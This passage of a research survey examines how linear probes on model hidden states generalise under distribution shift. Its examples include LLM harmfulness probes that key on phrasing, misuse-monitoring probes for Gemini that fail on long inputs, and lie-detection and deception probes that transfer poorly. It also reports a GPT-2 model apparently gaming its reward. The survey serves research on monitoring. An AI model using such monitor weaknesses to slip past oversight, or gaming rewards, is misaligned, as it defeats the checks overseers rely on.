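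In the next test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model, replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent while keeping the request's form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests still flagged 63–92% of these cleaned requests as harmful, although a probe that responds to harm should pass them. When GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned requests without changing their meaning, the probes correctly passed 83–100% of them, compared with 21–37% before the rewording.

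This is good evidence that how a request was phrased caused many of the false alarms. The recovery after rewording is less informative than it looks, because a probe that labels almost anything unlike its harmful training examples as harmless would also do well on reworded innocent text. The results on HarmBench and AdvBench suggest that these probes have that tendency.

Changing the probe or the layer made little difference. Logistic regression and a small nonlinear network also failed on the cleaned requests, and probes on the first and middle layers lost about as much on AdvBench as probes on the last. But three of the language models classified at least 96.5% of the HarmBench and AdvBench requests correctly when asked directly. In studies of hidden knowledge, by contrast, the probe does better than the model's output. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness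 and the probes do not use that understanding. That is plausible, but the models had the question about safety in their prompt when they answered. The question may have led them to compute something that is missing from the hidden states when the prompt contains only the request.

Probes work better when their training data prevent them from relying on alarming words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) fitted logistic regressions to XSTest, a collection in which 250 safe prompts use alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?") and 200 unsafe prompts use similar words to make harmful requests. When Tsatsos held out each type of prompt in turn, the probes on four models reached AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. Wang and colleagues' probes, trained on other data, had wrongly flagged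 40% to 80% of the safe XSTest prompts. The two studies used different models and layers, but together they suggest that probes can use hidden states to distinguish harm from alarming vocabulary when the training data require it.

Even these probes did worse on a new dataset, OR-Bench, which contains both toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. Their AUCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.84, against 0.64 for the text-only classifier, so they lost much of their advantage over it.

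Tsatsos also found that a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, because the toxic prompts received lower scores. Part of this drop may come from how the threshold was set rather than from the change of dataset. The probes' default threshold of zero caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, so the XSTest threshold must have been well above zero. With thousands of features and only 450 training prompts, a probe can easily give its own training examples extreme scores. If Tsatsos set the threshold on those scores, it would have been too high for new prompts from any source.

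Probes also rely on shortcuts like these outside safety research. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for how well someone writes a foreign language lost 37.9% of their performance on texts from a different source. The paper attributes the drop to the probes having learned the texts' language and topic, which correlated with proficiency in the training data.

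### A correctness direction that transfers

Other probes carry over to new data much better. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tried to predict whether a language model would answer a question correctly, using its hidden state h at the end of the question, before it had written anything. Their probe has no weights to optimise. They averaged the hidden states of questions that the model went on to answer correctly and of those it got wrong, and used the difference as a direction:

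w = μ_true − μ_false, score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖,

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. They computed w from TriviaQA, a large collection of general-knowledge questions, and applied it unchanged to five other sets. The table gives the range of AUCs over six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For comparison, it includes a classifier trained on the same TriviaQA questions from a numerical summary of their text, and the confidence that the models stated when asked.

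| Test questions | Direction from TriviaQA | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

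The text-only classifier was better than the direction on TriviaQA in five of the six models, but the direction was better on cities, birth years and sums in all six. Choosing between them by in-distribution score would usually have meant picking the one that transfers worse, as with the two probes in the bird example.

The TriviaQA direction stayed near chance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, however many TriviaQA questions Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used to compute it. On the other datasets, 2,560 questions were enough to match the performance of the full training set. Directions computed from GSM8K itself predicted success on GSM8K reasonably well, so the hidden states held some relevant information that the TriviaQA direction didn't capture.

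The same direction predicts success on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?" about as well as on trivia, which counts against the researchers' suggestion that models represent factual and arithmetic correctness separately. Word problems differ from both because they need several steps of reasoning, none of which the model has carried out when the probe reads its hidden state.

Probes that read hidden states during reasoning may transfer better. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe trained on GSM8K to predict eventual success did nearly as well on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, as a probe trained on OlympiadBench itself. Transfer in the other direction was only slightly worse. However, this probe was a small nonlinear network and both datasets were mathematical, and either difference might also explain the contrast with TriviaQA.

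### Truth probes and the layer they read

Probes for whether a statement is true vary widely in how well they transfer to new kinds of data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.95 for probes on Llama-3.3-70B when training and test statements came from the same dataset. Probes trained on any of five types of truth also worked on the other four. But probes trained on sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user against the facts, did not transfer to those five types. Probes trained on a kind of lying in which expectations were inverted had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types, well below the 0.5 expected by chance.

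A score far below chance means that the probe consistently ranks examples in the wrong order. In an extreme case from *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of the statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they almost always ranked false statements as more likely to be true than true ones.

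An early-layer probe would produce this pattern if it relied on a shortcut, such as detecting whether the things in a sentence belong together, as Paris and France do. Its output would match the truth for "Paris is in France" but not for "Paris is not in France". Middle-layer probes trained on the same statements also worked on negations, presumably because the network had by then combined "not" with the rest of the sentence. In-distribution scores were almost the same at both depths, so they did not reveal this difference.

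Layer choice mattered similarly in *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which trained a probe on 160 questions from one benchmark to detect whether a cause and its effect appear in the right order. On another benchmark, the probe's accuracy was near chance up to layer 16 but reached 84% to 91% at layer 24.

### When successful transfer is also suspect

Even perfect transfer between two datasets proves little if they share a shortcut. *Rift* (2026) describes probes that detect when a small language model has been lying about geography, science or history. Probes trained on one subject and tested on another had an AUC of 1.000 in all six pairings. But *Rift* acknowledges that the honest and dishonest answers may have differed in surface structure in all three subjects.

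A direct check is to train and test a text-only classifier on the same pair of datasets as the probe. Garg did this for several well-known probes, using only counts of short strings of letters and words as input. On some datasets of true and false statements that compare numbers, the text classifier was 97% to 99% accurate, because the label can be predicted from how the numbers are worded. A high probe score on those datasets is therefore uninformative. But when Garg trained the text classifier on the number statements and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translation, its accuracy fell to 49%, while the published probes scored 97%. The probes therefore weren't relying on wording common to both datasets.

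The same check was less favourable to probes that infer a user's age, gender, education or social status from a conversation. A text classifier scored 92% to 98%, compared with 94% to 98% for the published probes. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal these attributes, so we can't tell from the scores whether the model represents its users.

If independently fitted probes have similar directions, that is another sign of a shared feature. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) compares probes for machine-written text across 16 datasets. The probes' directions were highly similar within a benchmark and moderately similar between benchmarks, which is consistent with their good performance on new data. The probes could still rely on a shortcut that all 16 datasets share.

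A probe can also keep working when only one aspect of the data changes. In *Legible Failures*, a frozen probe predicted a model's errors better than the model's own confidence did when the vocabulary, the filler text or the number of competing items changed. The probe's advantage averaged 0.10 across these changes and was positive in all six models.

### Long inputs

Almost every deployed probe will be used on inputs whose lengths differ from those in its training data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that monitor requests to Google's language model for misuse. Their probes scored individual tokens (words or word fragments) and combined the scores into one for the whole input. Many probes average the token scores, and Kramár and colleagues found that a combining rule that works on short inputs can fail on very long ones.

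Taking the highest score, or the highest average over any short stretch of text, gave better results. But the highest of a million scores tends to exceed the highest of a hundred even if nothing relevant is present, and some of the probes that took the single highest score raised many false alarms on long ordinary inputs.

Training on long inputs also worked, but it took about 22 times the resources of training on short ones. Better ways of combining scores achieved nearly the same overall error without long training inputs. But no single probe was best under all the shifts that Kramár and colleagues tried, and they conclude that broad generalisation takes varied training data as well as a suitable design. They also found it useful to pass only the uncertain cases to a full language model.

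### Telling a shortcut from a change in the features

Either of the two causes can lower a probe's score under shift, and refitting the probe helps to distinguish them. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* reports that its probes did well when refitted to each dataset, and concludes from this that the information about whether an answer is correct survives the shift but its relationship to the hidden states changes.

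That conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence. In the bird example, refitting on random backgrounds also restores the probe's performance, even though the encoder represents shape the same way throughout. Fitting a single probe to both datasets together and testing it on new examples from each would distinguish the two cases. If it does well on both, one direction works for both datasets, and the original probe used a worse one. If only separate probes do well, the features must relate to the label differently in the two datasets, at least as far as a linear function can detect.

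In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had AUCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. The paper attributes these low scores to a mismatch in direction and recommends training the probe on several datasets together rather than penalising its weights more heavily. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) instead restricts the probe to a few principal components of the training features. Choosing these components is difficult, since neither a ranking computed from the training domain nor one computed from the new domain picked out the right set.

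In a simple case, we can calculate how far features must move before a probe performs noticeably worse. Suppose the two classes form equal, round clouds of points, and the line between their centres rotates by an angle θ while the probe stays fixed. The separation between the classes, as measured by the probe, is then multiplied by cos θ. A rotation of 30° would lower an AUC of 0.90 only to 0.87, and a rotation of 60° would lower it to 0.74.

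Tsatsos measured such rotations by changing the model instead of the data. Further training on text from a stronger reasoning model (distillation) rotated the direction between safe and unsafe XSTest prompts by 30° to 35°. The old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation available in the new models, more than the 82% to 86% that the formula predicts. Their AUCs changed by at most 0.011. Part of the rotation may have been perpendicular to the probe's weights, which would not affect its scores. A visible change in the features is therefore weak evidence that a probe has stopped working.

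### Feature contamination

Features can also change with the data in ways that harm generalisation. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network can fail under shift even when the background was never correlated with the label, so the usual explanation, that the network learned a spurious feature, doesn't cover every case.

Their data model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, which are equally common. Each input is a sum of features m_j, which are all perpendicular to each other:

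x = y · Σ_core z_j m_j + Σ_background z_j m_j.

The strengths z_j are independent random numbers that all lie between 0 and 1 in training. The core part therefore changes sign with the label, while the background part does not depend on the label. After the shift, the background strengths lie between −1 and 0, but the core part does not change. The shift would therefore not affect a model that used only the core features.

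The network is a layer of neurons followed by fixed output weights a_k:

h(x) = Σ_k a_k · ReLU(w_k · x).

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a neuron outputs zero unless w_k · x is positive. Training then goes wrong in three steps.

1. **The neurons specialise.** From its random start, a neuron may fire slightly more for one class. Training reinforces this until many neurons fire for almost every example of one class and almost none of the other.
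2. **The neurons absorb the background.** Each training step moves a neuron's weights towards the examples of its preferred class and away from those of the other class, but only examples on which it fires count. Since it rarely fires for the other class, there is little to cancel the background it picks up from its own.
3. **The shift silences them.** A neuron now adds core and background together before the ReLU. When the background turns negative, it drags the sum down, and the neuron's response to the core features shrinks or disappears.

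The second step can be written as a formula. Let p₊ be the probability that a neuron fires for its preferred class, p₋ the probability for the other class, and μ_j the average strength of background feature j. If firing depends on the class but hardly on this one feature, the pull on the neuron's weight for feature j is proportional to

½ μ_j (p₊ − p₋).

With μ_j = 0.5, p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.1, the pull is 0.2. In a linear network, every example counts, as if both probabilities were 1, so the pull is exactly 0. Zhang and colleagues prove that linear networks in this setting learn almost none of the background, while ReLU networks learn it even with weight decay.

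Some invented numbers illustrate the third step. Suppose the core features contribute +1 to a neuron for its preferred class and −1 for the other, and the background contributes +0.4 in training. The neuron's output is then 1.4 for its preferred class and 0 for the other. If the shift changes the background's contribution to −0.8, the output for the preferred class drops to 0.2. For an example whose core features contribute only 0.7, the output drops to 0.

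Retraining the final layer could amplify the 0.2, but it can't recover a signal from neurons that no longer activate. The same is true of a linear probe on these neurons, even though it would have scored very well before the shift.

According to the theorem, the network's loss becomes small on the training distribution but stays large after the shift. This is the hinge loss, which also penalises correct answers with a small margin, so we can't infer from it how many answers would be wrong. The theorem also covers only networks with one hidden layer. Zhang and colleagues found the same mixing in simulations with other activation functions and optimisers. When they added red borders that were unrelated to the classes to CIFAR-10 photographs, visualisations of a deep network's features took on a colour cast. These images suggest that contamination happens in deep networks, but they don't show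 how much it reduces accuracy.

### Students of a robust teacher

Zhang and colleagues arrived at this theory after an experiment in which they trained a network directly on good features. The teacher was a pretrained encoder such as CLIP, which was trained on a very large collection of captioned images and works unusually well on new kinds of images. The student had the same architecture but started with random weights. They trained it to reproduce the teacher's feature vector for each training image, then fitted a linear probe to each encoder on in-distribution data and tested both probes on in-distribution and shifted images. The study covered six pretrained models and eight benchmarks.

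To compare encoders fairly, they used effective robustness, a measure from earlier work by Rohan Taori and colleagues. Models that do better on ordinary test images usually do better on shifted ones too, so a raw score under shift partly reflects general ability. Effective robustness subtracts what one would expect:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(in-distribution accuracy),

where β is the trend among standard models trained only on in-distribution data. Suppose that standard models with 75% in-distribution accuracy typically score 50% on shifted images. A probe on the teacher with 75% and 66% has an effective robustness of 16 points. A probe on the student with 75% and 58% has 8 points, half as much.

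In the real experiments, the students' probes had about the same in-distribution accuracy as the teachers', so the copying worked on familiar images. On the five benchmarks based on ImageNet, the students closed only about half of the average gap in effective robustness between standard models and their teachers. They did even worse on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, and on DomainNet, which mixes photographs with drawings and other styles.

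Probes on two encoders can therefore be equally accurate on one distribution and differ widely in accuracy on another. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations can't explain the gap, because a student that copies its teacher's features should inherit the teacher's spurious correlations too. They also reject the idea that CLIP had already seen the test images, citing work in which CLIP remained robust when trained without similar images.

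A simpler explanation may be that the student matched its teacher only on the training images, and many functions that agree on those images disagree elsewhere. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that infinitely many processes could have produced the data in a training window to within a given tolerance, and that they can diverge without limit outside it. No in-distribution criterion alone can reliably tell them apart. On this view, we would expect students to fall short of a teacher that learned from far more varied images, with or without contamination. Contamination would be one reason why a network learns a bad function among the many that fit.

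Recent work has mostly developed related ideas and has not tested contamination itself decisively. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) also analyses small ReLU networks, but its irrelevant feature is correlated with the label, a condition that Zhang and colleagues removed. Leng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification*, attribute better performance under shift to the diversity of the features a network learns. In *CLIP-RD* (2026), a student trained to preserve relations between the teacher's features scored 1.1 to 2.0 points higher on shifted versions of ImageNet than a student trained with an earlier method. The way a student copies its teacher evidently affects performance under shift too, but the effect is much smaller than the gap that Zhang and colleagues found.

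Effective robustness has also been criticised as a measure. It assumes a steady trend between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under shift. According to *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), that trend is often an artefact of pooling very different test images, and it breaks down within coherent subsets of widely used benchmarks. So a student that closes half the gap on average may close nearly all of it on some kinds of image and none on others.

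Zhang and colleagues conjecture that varied pretraining helps by making a network represent background features linearly, without removing them, so that they interfere less with the core features. Their evidence is only preliminary. Their theory also implies that restricting training to the directions of the core features would prevent contamination, but nobody knows how to find those directions without being told which features are core.

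## Whether a probe score predicts how a model will do after fine-tuning or transfer

People who need an image classifier usually start with a pretrained encoder. They either fit a linear readout to its frozen features or fine-tune it, which means training its weights further on the new task. They often choose between encoders by comparing linear probe scores on ImageNet. That ranking can reverse when labels are scarce, and it can predict poorly how the same encoders will do after fine-tuning.

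### Four sources of error in a probe score

Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, split a linear probe's error rate into four parts. They studied 169 vision encoders, nearly all of which learned without class labels. Their formula is

R_U,S = R_Φ,F + (R_A,F − R_Φ,F) + (R_A,S − R_A,F) + (R_U,S − R_A,S).

The first subscript describes the encoder. Φ is the best encoder the architecture allows, A is the one the pretraining method would produce from unlimited images, and U is the one it produced from a finite set. The second subscript describes the probe, which is either the best possible linear one (F) or one fitted to a finite set of labelled examples (S). The terms cancel in pairs, so the four parts always add up to the total error.

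Pretraining extra encoders would cost too much, so Dubois and colleagues estimate all four error rates without doing so.

1. For R_Φ,F, they take the training error of a network with the same architecture that learned from labels.
2. For R_A,F, they take the probe's error on its own training images.
3. For R_A,S, they withhold some training images from the probe, though not from the encoder, and take the probe's error on those.
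4. For R_U,S, they take the probe's error on the test images, which are new to both.

The table compares two of the encoders, SwAV (here a very wide ResNet-50) and MSN (a large vision transformer). The figures are percentage points of error on ImageNet.

| Part of the error | Cause | SwAV | MSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | The architecture can't do the task | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Usability | Pretraining leaves the classes hard to separate linearly | 0.24 | 4.54 |
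| Probe generalisation | The probe has a limited number of labels | 19.85 | 12.60 |
| Encoder generalisation | The encoder had a limited number of images | 3.67 | 7.96 |
| Total | | 23.76 | 25.66 |

With all the labels, a probe scores 76% on SwAV's features and 74% on MSN's. With three labelled images per class, it scores 37% on SwAV's and 63% on MSN's. SwAV's features separate the training images almost perfectly, but a probe needs many labels to find a separation that also works on new images. The best fit on MSN's features is slightly worse, but a probe can find it with far fewer labels.

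This was not a peculiarity of one pair. Dubois and colleagues sorted their encoders into five overlapping categories by architecture and pretraining data, and in none of them was the best encoder with all labels also the best with three per class. They also fitted a formula for the error with n labels, where N is the full number and the E terms are the four parts:

R(n) ≈ E_app + E_enc + 0.49 E_use + (0.51 E_use + E_probe) · (N/n)^0.15.

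The formula explained 94% of the variance in held-out results. For SwAV and MSN at three images per class, it predicts errors of about 53% and 48%, but the measured errors were 63% and 37%. So it predicts the reversal, but the gap it predicts is only about a fifth of the measured one. Anyone with few labels would do better to fit a probe to that many labels and measure its error.

Even for a single encoder, the score depends on which features the probe receives. With a small vision transformer called MUGS, using 384 features instead of 1,536 lowered the probe's accuracy from 77.3% to 77.0% when it was trained on all the labels, but raised it from 49.6% to 57.9% when it was trained on three labels per class. More features make the classes easier to separate, but also make it easier for the probe to overfit.

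Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images, do poorly under linear probes but well after fine-tuning. Dubois and colleagues attribute the poor probe scores to usability error, which means that the encoder keeps the information but not in a form a linear probe can use. This error ranged from 6 to 20 points in the three masked autoencoders they tested. Fine-tuning can change the form, so a low probe score is a weak reason to reject an encoder that one intends to fine-tune.

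### How fine-tuning can distort good features

A high probe score can overestimate how well a model will do after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning may damage the features that earned the score. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared linear probes with fine-tuning on six training datasets and ten shifted test sets. In one comparison, models were trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. In another, they were trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe. The table gives average accuracy.

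| Method | In-distribution | Under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probe first, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Their explanation starts from a network in which the encoder is also linear, f(x) = w · Bx, with B as the encoder and w as the readout. For squared error, each step of gradient descent changes B in proportion to

w · Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i)) x_iᵀ,

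where the sum runs over the training examples. If an input u is perpendicular to every training input, each product x_iᵀu is zero, so the features Bu stay exactly as they were. Fine-tuning changes the features only in directions that the training data cover, while the readout, which applies to all inputs, adapts to the changed ones.

A case with two inputs and one feature can be solved by hand. Suppose the correct output is y = 2x₁ + 2x₂ and the pretrained feature is x₁ + x₂, which only needs to be doubled. In the training data, x₂ is always 0.

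A linear probe learns to multiply the feature by 2 and is then right everywhere. Fine-tuning starts with a readout weight w of 0 and increases both w and b, the feature's weight on x₁, until w · b = 2. With very small steps, w² − b² keeps its starting value of −1, so training ends at w ≈ 1.25 and b ≈ 1.60. The feature's weight on x₂ is still 1, so the network's output is 2x₁ + 1.25x₂. The network makes no errors on data like the training data, but the correct weight on x₂ is 2.

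The remedy is to start fine-tuning from the trained probe. In the same example, starting from the probe's weight of 2 gives zero training error, so fine-tuning changes nothing. With imperfect features, some training error remains, so fine-tuning can still improve the fit, but it tends to change the features less. Starting from a probe gave the best average results both in-distribution and under distribution shift.

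Kumar and colleagues prove that, in the linear network, fine-tuning has some error under shift throughout training, so stopping early doesn't remove it. In their experiments, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy under shift even when they used the shifted test data to choose its stopping point and learning rate. Linear probes chosen in the same way averaged 67.1%.

Three of the ten test sets account for most of the average gap. The probe led by 24 points on the sketch-to-other-styles shift and by 18 on each of two ImageNet variants, one with artistic renditions and one with photographs selected to be difficult. On the other seven, its lead averaged little more than one point. It still won on five of those seven, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. Since the probe did slightly worse in-distribution, its advantage in effective robustness would be larger than the raw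 gap.

The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the outcome. On a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The features of shifted images moved less, as the theory predicts, but they still moved 89% as far, even though the theory treats them as nearly fixed. Training a linear probe before fine-tuning reduced both distances by a factor of more than 15, which fits the theory better.

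Kumar and colleagues also tested when the result reverses and fine-tuning does better than the probe. With features from an older pretraining method, fine-tuning scored 71% under distribution shift and the probe scored 66%. On a test set that closely resembles CIFAR-10, fine-tuning scored 92.3% and the probe 82.7%. So the probe has an advantage only if the pretrained features are good and the shift is large.

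They expected the problem to grow as pretraining improves. Results on ImageNet-RIB, a 2026 benchmark, are consistent with this, since models with more diverse pretraining lost more of their robustness when fine-tuned.

### A robot policy that forgets only under shift

The same pattern appears in Pi0, a robot-control model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pi0 on ten simulated tasks, one after another, such as putting a bowl on a stove. Half of each training batch came from stored examples of earlier tasks. The researchers repeated this for four sets of tasks.

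They measured forgetting as the average drop in a task's success rate after the model had learned it. In the original scenes, the drop was between −0.04 and 0.03, so the model forgot almost nothing. They then changed the lighting, camera angle, object layout and four other aspects of the scenes. In the changed scenes, success was already lower when the model had just learned a task, and it fell by a further 0.16 to 0.48 on average as training went on. Success often reached zero after one or two more tasks, which tests in the original scenes alone would have missed.

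Ruiz and colleagues fitted linear probes to predict the positions of the robot's gripper and the object it was handling. Probes fitted and tested on the original scenes did well, particularly for the gripper. Testing those probes on the changed scenes gave the worst results of any combination of fitting and test scenes in more than 90% of cases, while refitting probes to the changed scenes recovered much of the loss. The researchers conclude that the information is still present but misaligned with the readout.

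Two things weaken that conclusion. First, as in the bird example, refitting also restores the score of a probe that had relied on a shortcut. Second, the transferred probes' median R² for the object's position was −1.32 in the layers that combine images and text, but a constant error could produce a score that low. A probe that tracked the object perfectly but always placed it 1.5 standard deviations too far to one side would score about the same. A correlation between the predicted and actual positions would have shown whether the probes still tracked the object.

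The features also drifted more on the altered scenes than on the original ones, especially in the part of the model that produces actions. The two-input example doesn't predict this. The stored examples may explain it, since they limit how much the features change on familiar scenes but not on others. However, Ruiz and colleagues recorded the two sets of scenes with different versions of the model, which could account for part of the difference. They tested one model with one random seed, so we don't yet know how common this is in robot policies.

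### Measuring how easily a probe can extract a feature

Fine-tuning starts from what the pretrained encoder makes available, so how easily a feature can be extracted may matter as well as whether it can be extracted at all. Description-length probing measures how easily. Voita and Titov imagine a sender who has the features and the labels, and who transmits the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the features.

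1. Send the first small block of labels without any compression, at log₂ K bits each for K classes.
2. Both sides fit the same probe to the labels sent so far.
3. Use the probe's predictions to compress the next, larger block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has every label.

The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1} | features),

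where t_i is the number of labels sent after block i, and p_i is the probability given by a probe fitted to those labels. A feature that a probe can pick up from a few examples gives a short code.

Suppose 800 yes-or-no labels are sent in blocks that end at labels 100, 200, 400 and 800, and the first block takes one bit per label. For one property, the probe needs only 0.3 bits per label from the second block onwards, so the total is 100 + 30 + 60 + 120 = 310 bits. For another, it needs 0.9 bits per label in the second block, 0.6 in the third and 0.3 in the last, so the total is 430 bits. The two probes do equally well on the last block, so comparing their final scores would not show this difference.

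Voita and Titov applied this to the part-of-speech control task, which gives every word a fixed random tag. They used a nonlinear probe with two hidden layers on ELMo. Each cell gives the result for real tags, followed by the result for random tags.

| Features | Accuracy | Code length (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo's input word vectors | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
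| Second layer | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took 75% more bits to encode. On the first layer, accuracy differed by less than six points between the two tasks, while code length differed by a factor of more than five. Code length was also stable across ten probe designs, unlike selectivity, which is the accuracy gap between the two tasks.

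### Fine-tuned models tend to use the easier feature

In the bird example, the readout gave more weight to the background because the background matched the label more often. A network can also come to rely on a spurious feature because it is easy to extract. Charles Lovering and colleagues found that fine-tuned language models are more likely to rely on features that were easy to extract after pretraining, even when those features predict the label less well. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) builds on their experiments.

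Cruz and colleagues tested whether this also holds for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of correct answers. They trained the small language model GPT-2 to continue film reviews. It earned a high reward for positive text if the prompt had a target feature, such as a rating above 6 out of 10, and for negative text otherwise. A spurious feature, such as the word "review" before the rating, accompanied the target in training. For each pair of features, the researchers divided the spurious feature's code length by the target's. A higher ratio means the target is relatively easier to extract.

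When the two features always occurred together in training, the rewards favoured neither feature. On test prompts that contained only one of them, the model earned more reward the higher this ratio was, so it was more likely to have learned the target when the target was easy to extract.

Counterexamples helped, but harder targets needed more of them. In three tasks with increasingly hard targets, the model did well on prompts with only the spurious feature once such prompts made up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data, respectively. The 50% result may not be a success, because the model's reward on prompts with both features dropped sharply. Cruz and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt, which would earn full reward on prompts without the target.

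Results on prompts with only the target were mixed, and the researchers left out runs in which training failed. Still, the experiments suggest that probing a model before fine-tuning can help identify likely shortcuts. Two features with equal probe accuracy may have very different code lengths, and the model is more likely to use the one with the shorter code as a shortcut.

### Less biased answers and more decodable bias

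After fine-tuning, ease of extraction is no longer a reliable sign of what a model uses. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied BERT models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such models tend to answer yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. Debiasing methods discourage this with the help of a weak model that has learned mainly the shortcut. One of them trains the main model on the loss

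−(1 − p_weak)^γ · log p_main,

where each p is the probability that a model gives to the correct label. If the weak model already gets an example right, the example counts for little, and a larger γ strengthens the effect.

The table shows results for one form of the shortcut, in which the second sentence is a run of consecutive words from the first. Compression is the length of an uncompressed code divided by the length a linear probe achieves, so a higher value means the probe can detect the overlap more easily. The last column is accuracy on sentence pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

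| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy | Accuracy where the shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained BERT | 1.4 | 64.9% | not applicable |
| Pretrained BERT | 1.9 | 80.9% | not applicable |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 91.3% | 6.5% |
| Most accurate debiased model | 4.7 | 95.1% | 57.6% |

The debiased model relied much less on the shortcut, but a probe could detect the overlap more easily in its hidden features. All eight debiased models in this comparison had higher compression than the ordinary one, and increasing γ within a single method also raised compression. This may be because a network needs to detect overlap in order to discount it, but Mendelson and Belinkov didn't test that.

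They also report that the methods which improved robustness most tended to raise compression most. That claim is less secure, as it rests on seven correlations, each across six to eight models. Six were positive, but none was individually significant at the 5% level. On another dataset, two methods made the model more robust while slightly lowering compression.

Cruz and colleagues measured how easily features could be extracted before fine-tuning, and used this to predict what the model would learn. These findings don't contradict theirs, because Mendelson and Belinkov measured ease of extraction after fine-tuning, when training had already determined how the readout uses each feature.

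### Geometric markers of transfer

Another approach is to predict transfer from the shape of the features. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, treat the features of each class as a cloud of points. They relate the critical dimension, the measure of class separation used to study grokking, to three properties of the P clouds:

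N_crit = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + R⁻²)).

D is the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions of variation within a class that matter for telling classes apart. R is the spread of a class relative to its centre. Ψ, the utility, lies between 0 and 1 and is low when the network has compressed its classes more than is needed to separate them. As each class shrinks to a point, Ψ approaches 0.

Chou and colleagues trained five kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with many different settings, then froze each encoder and fitted a linear probe to CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Networks with a smaller D tended to transfer worse to the new classes, even though a smaller D makes classes easier to separate. Chou and colleagues think a low D or Ψ means the network has specialised in the few features needed for the classes it was trained on.

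Chou and colleagues report in their conference poster that, with one standard optimiser, the correlation between D and the new probe's accuracy ranged from 0.68 to 0.95 across the five architectures. For in-distribution accuracy, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.76.

They then applied the markers to 20 public architectures, each available with two sets of ImageNet weights, the second always more accurate on ImageNet. When D and Ψ were both higher for one set, they predicted that it would transfer better to nine other image datasets. These predictions were right 73% of the time, compared with 37% for choosing by ImageNet accuracy.

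The two percentages cover different sets of comparisons. The 73% is 92 of 126, from 14 architectures, while the 37% matches 67 of 180, from all 20. The poster includes a prediction for a fifteenth architecture, which brings the markers to 97 of 135, or 72%. ImageNet accuracy was right about a third of the time on those 15, so the gap remains when both are measured on the same architectures.

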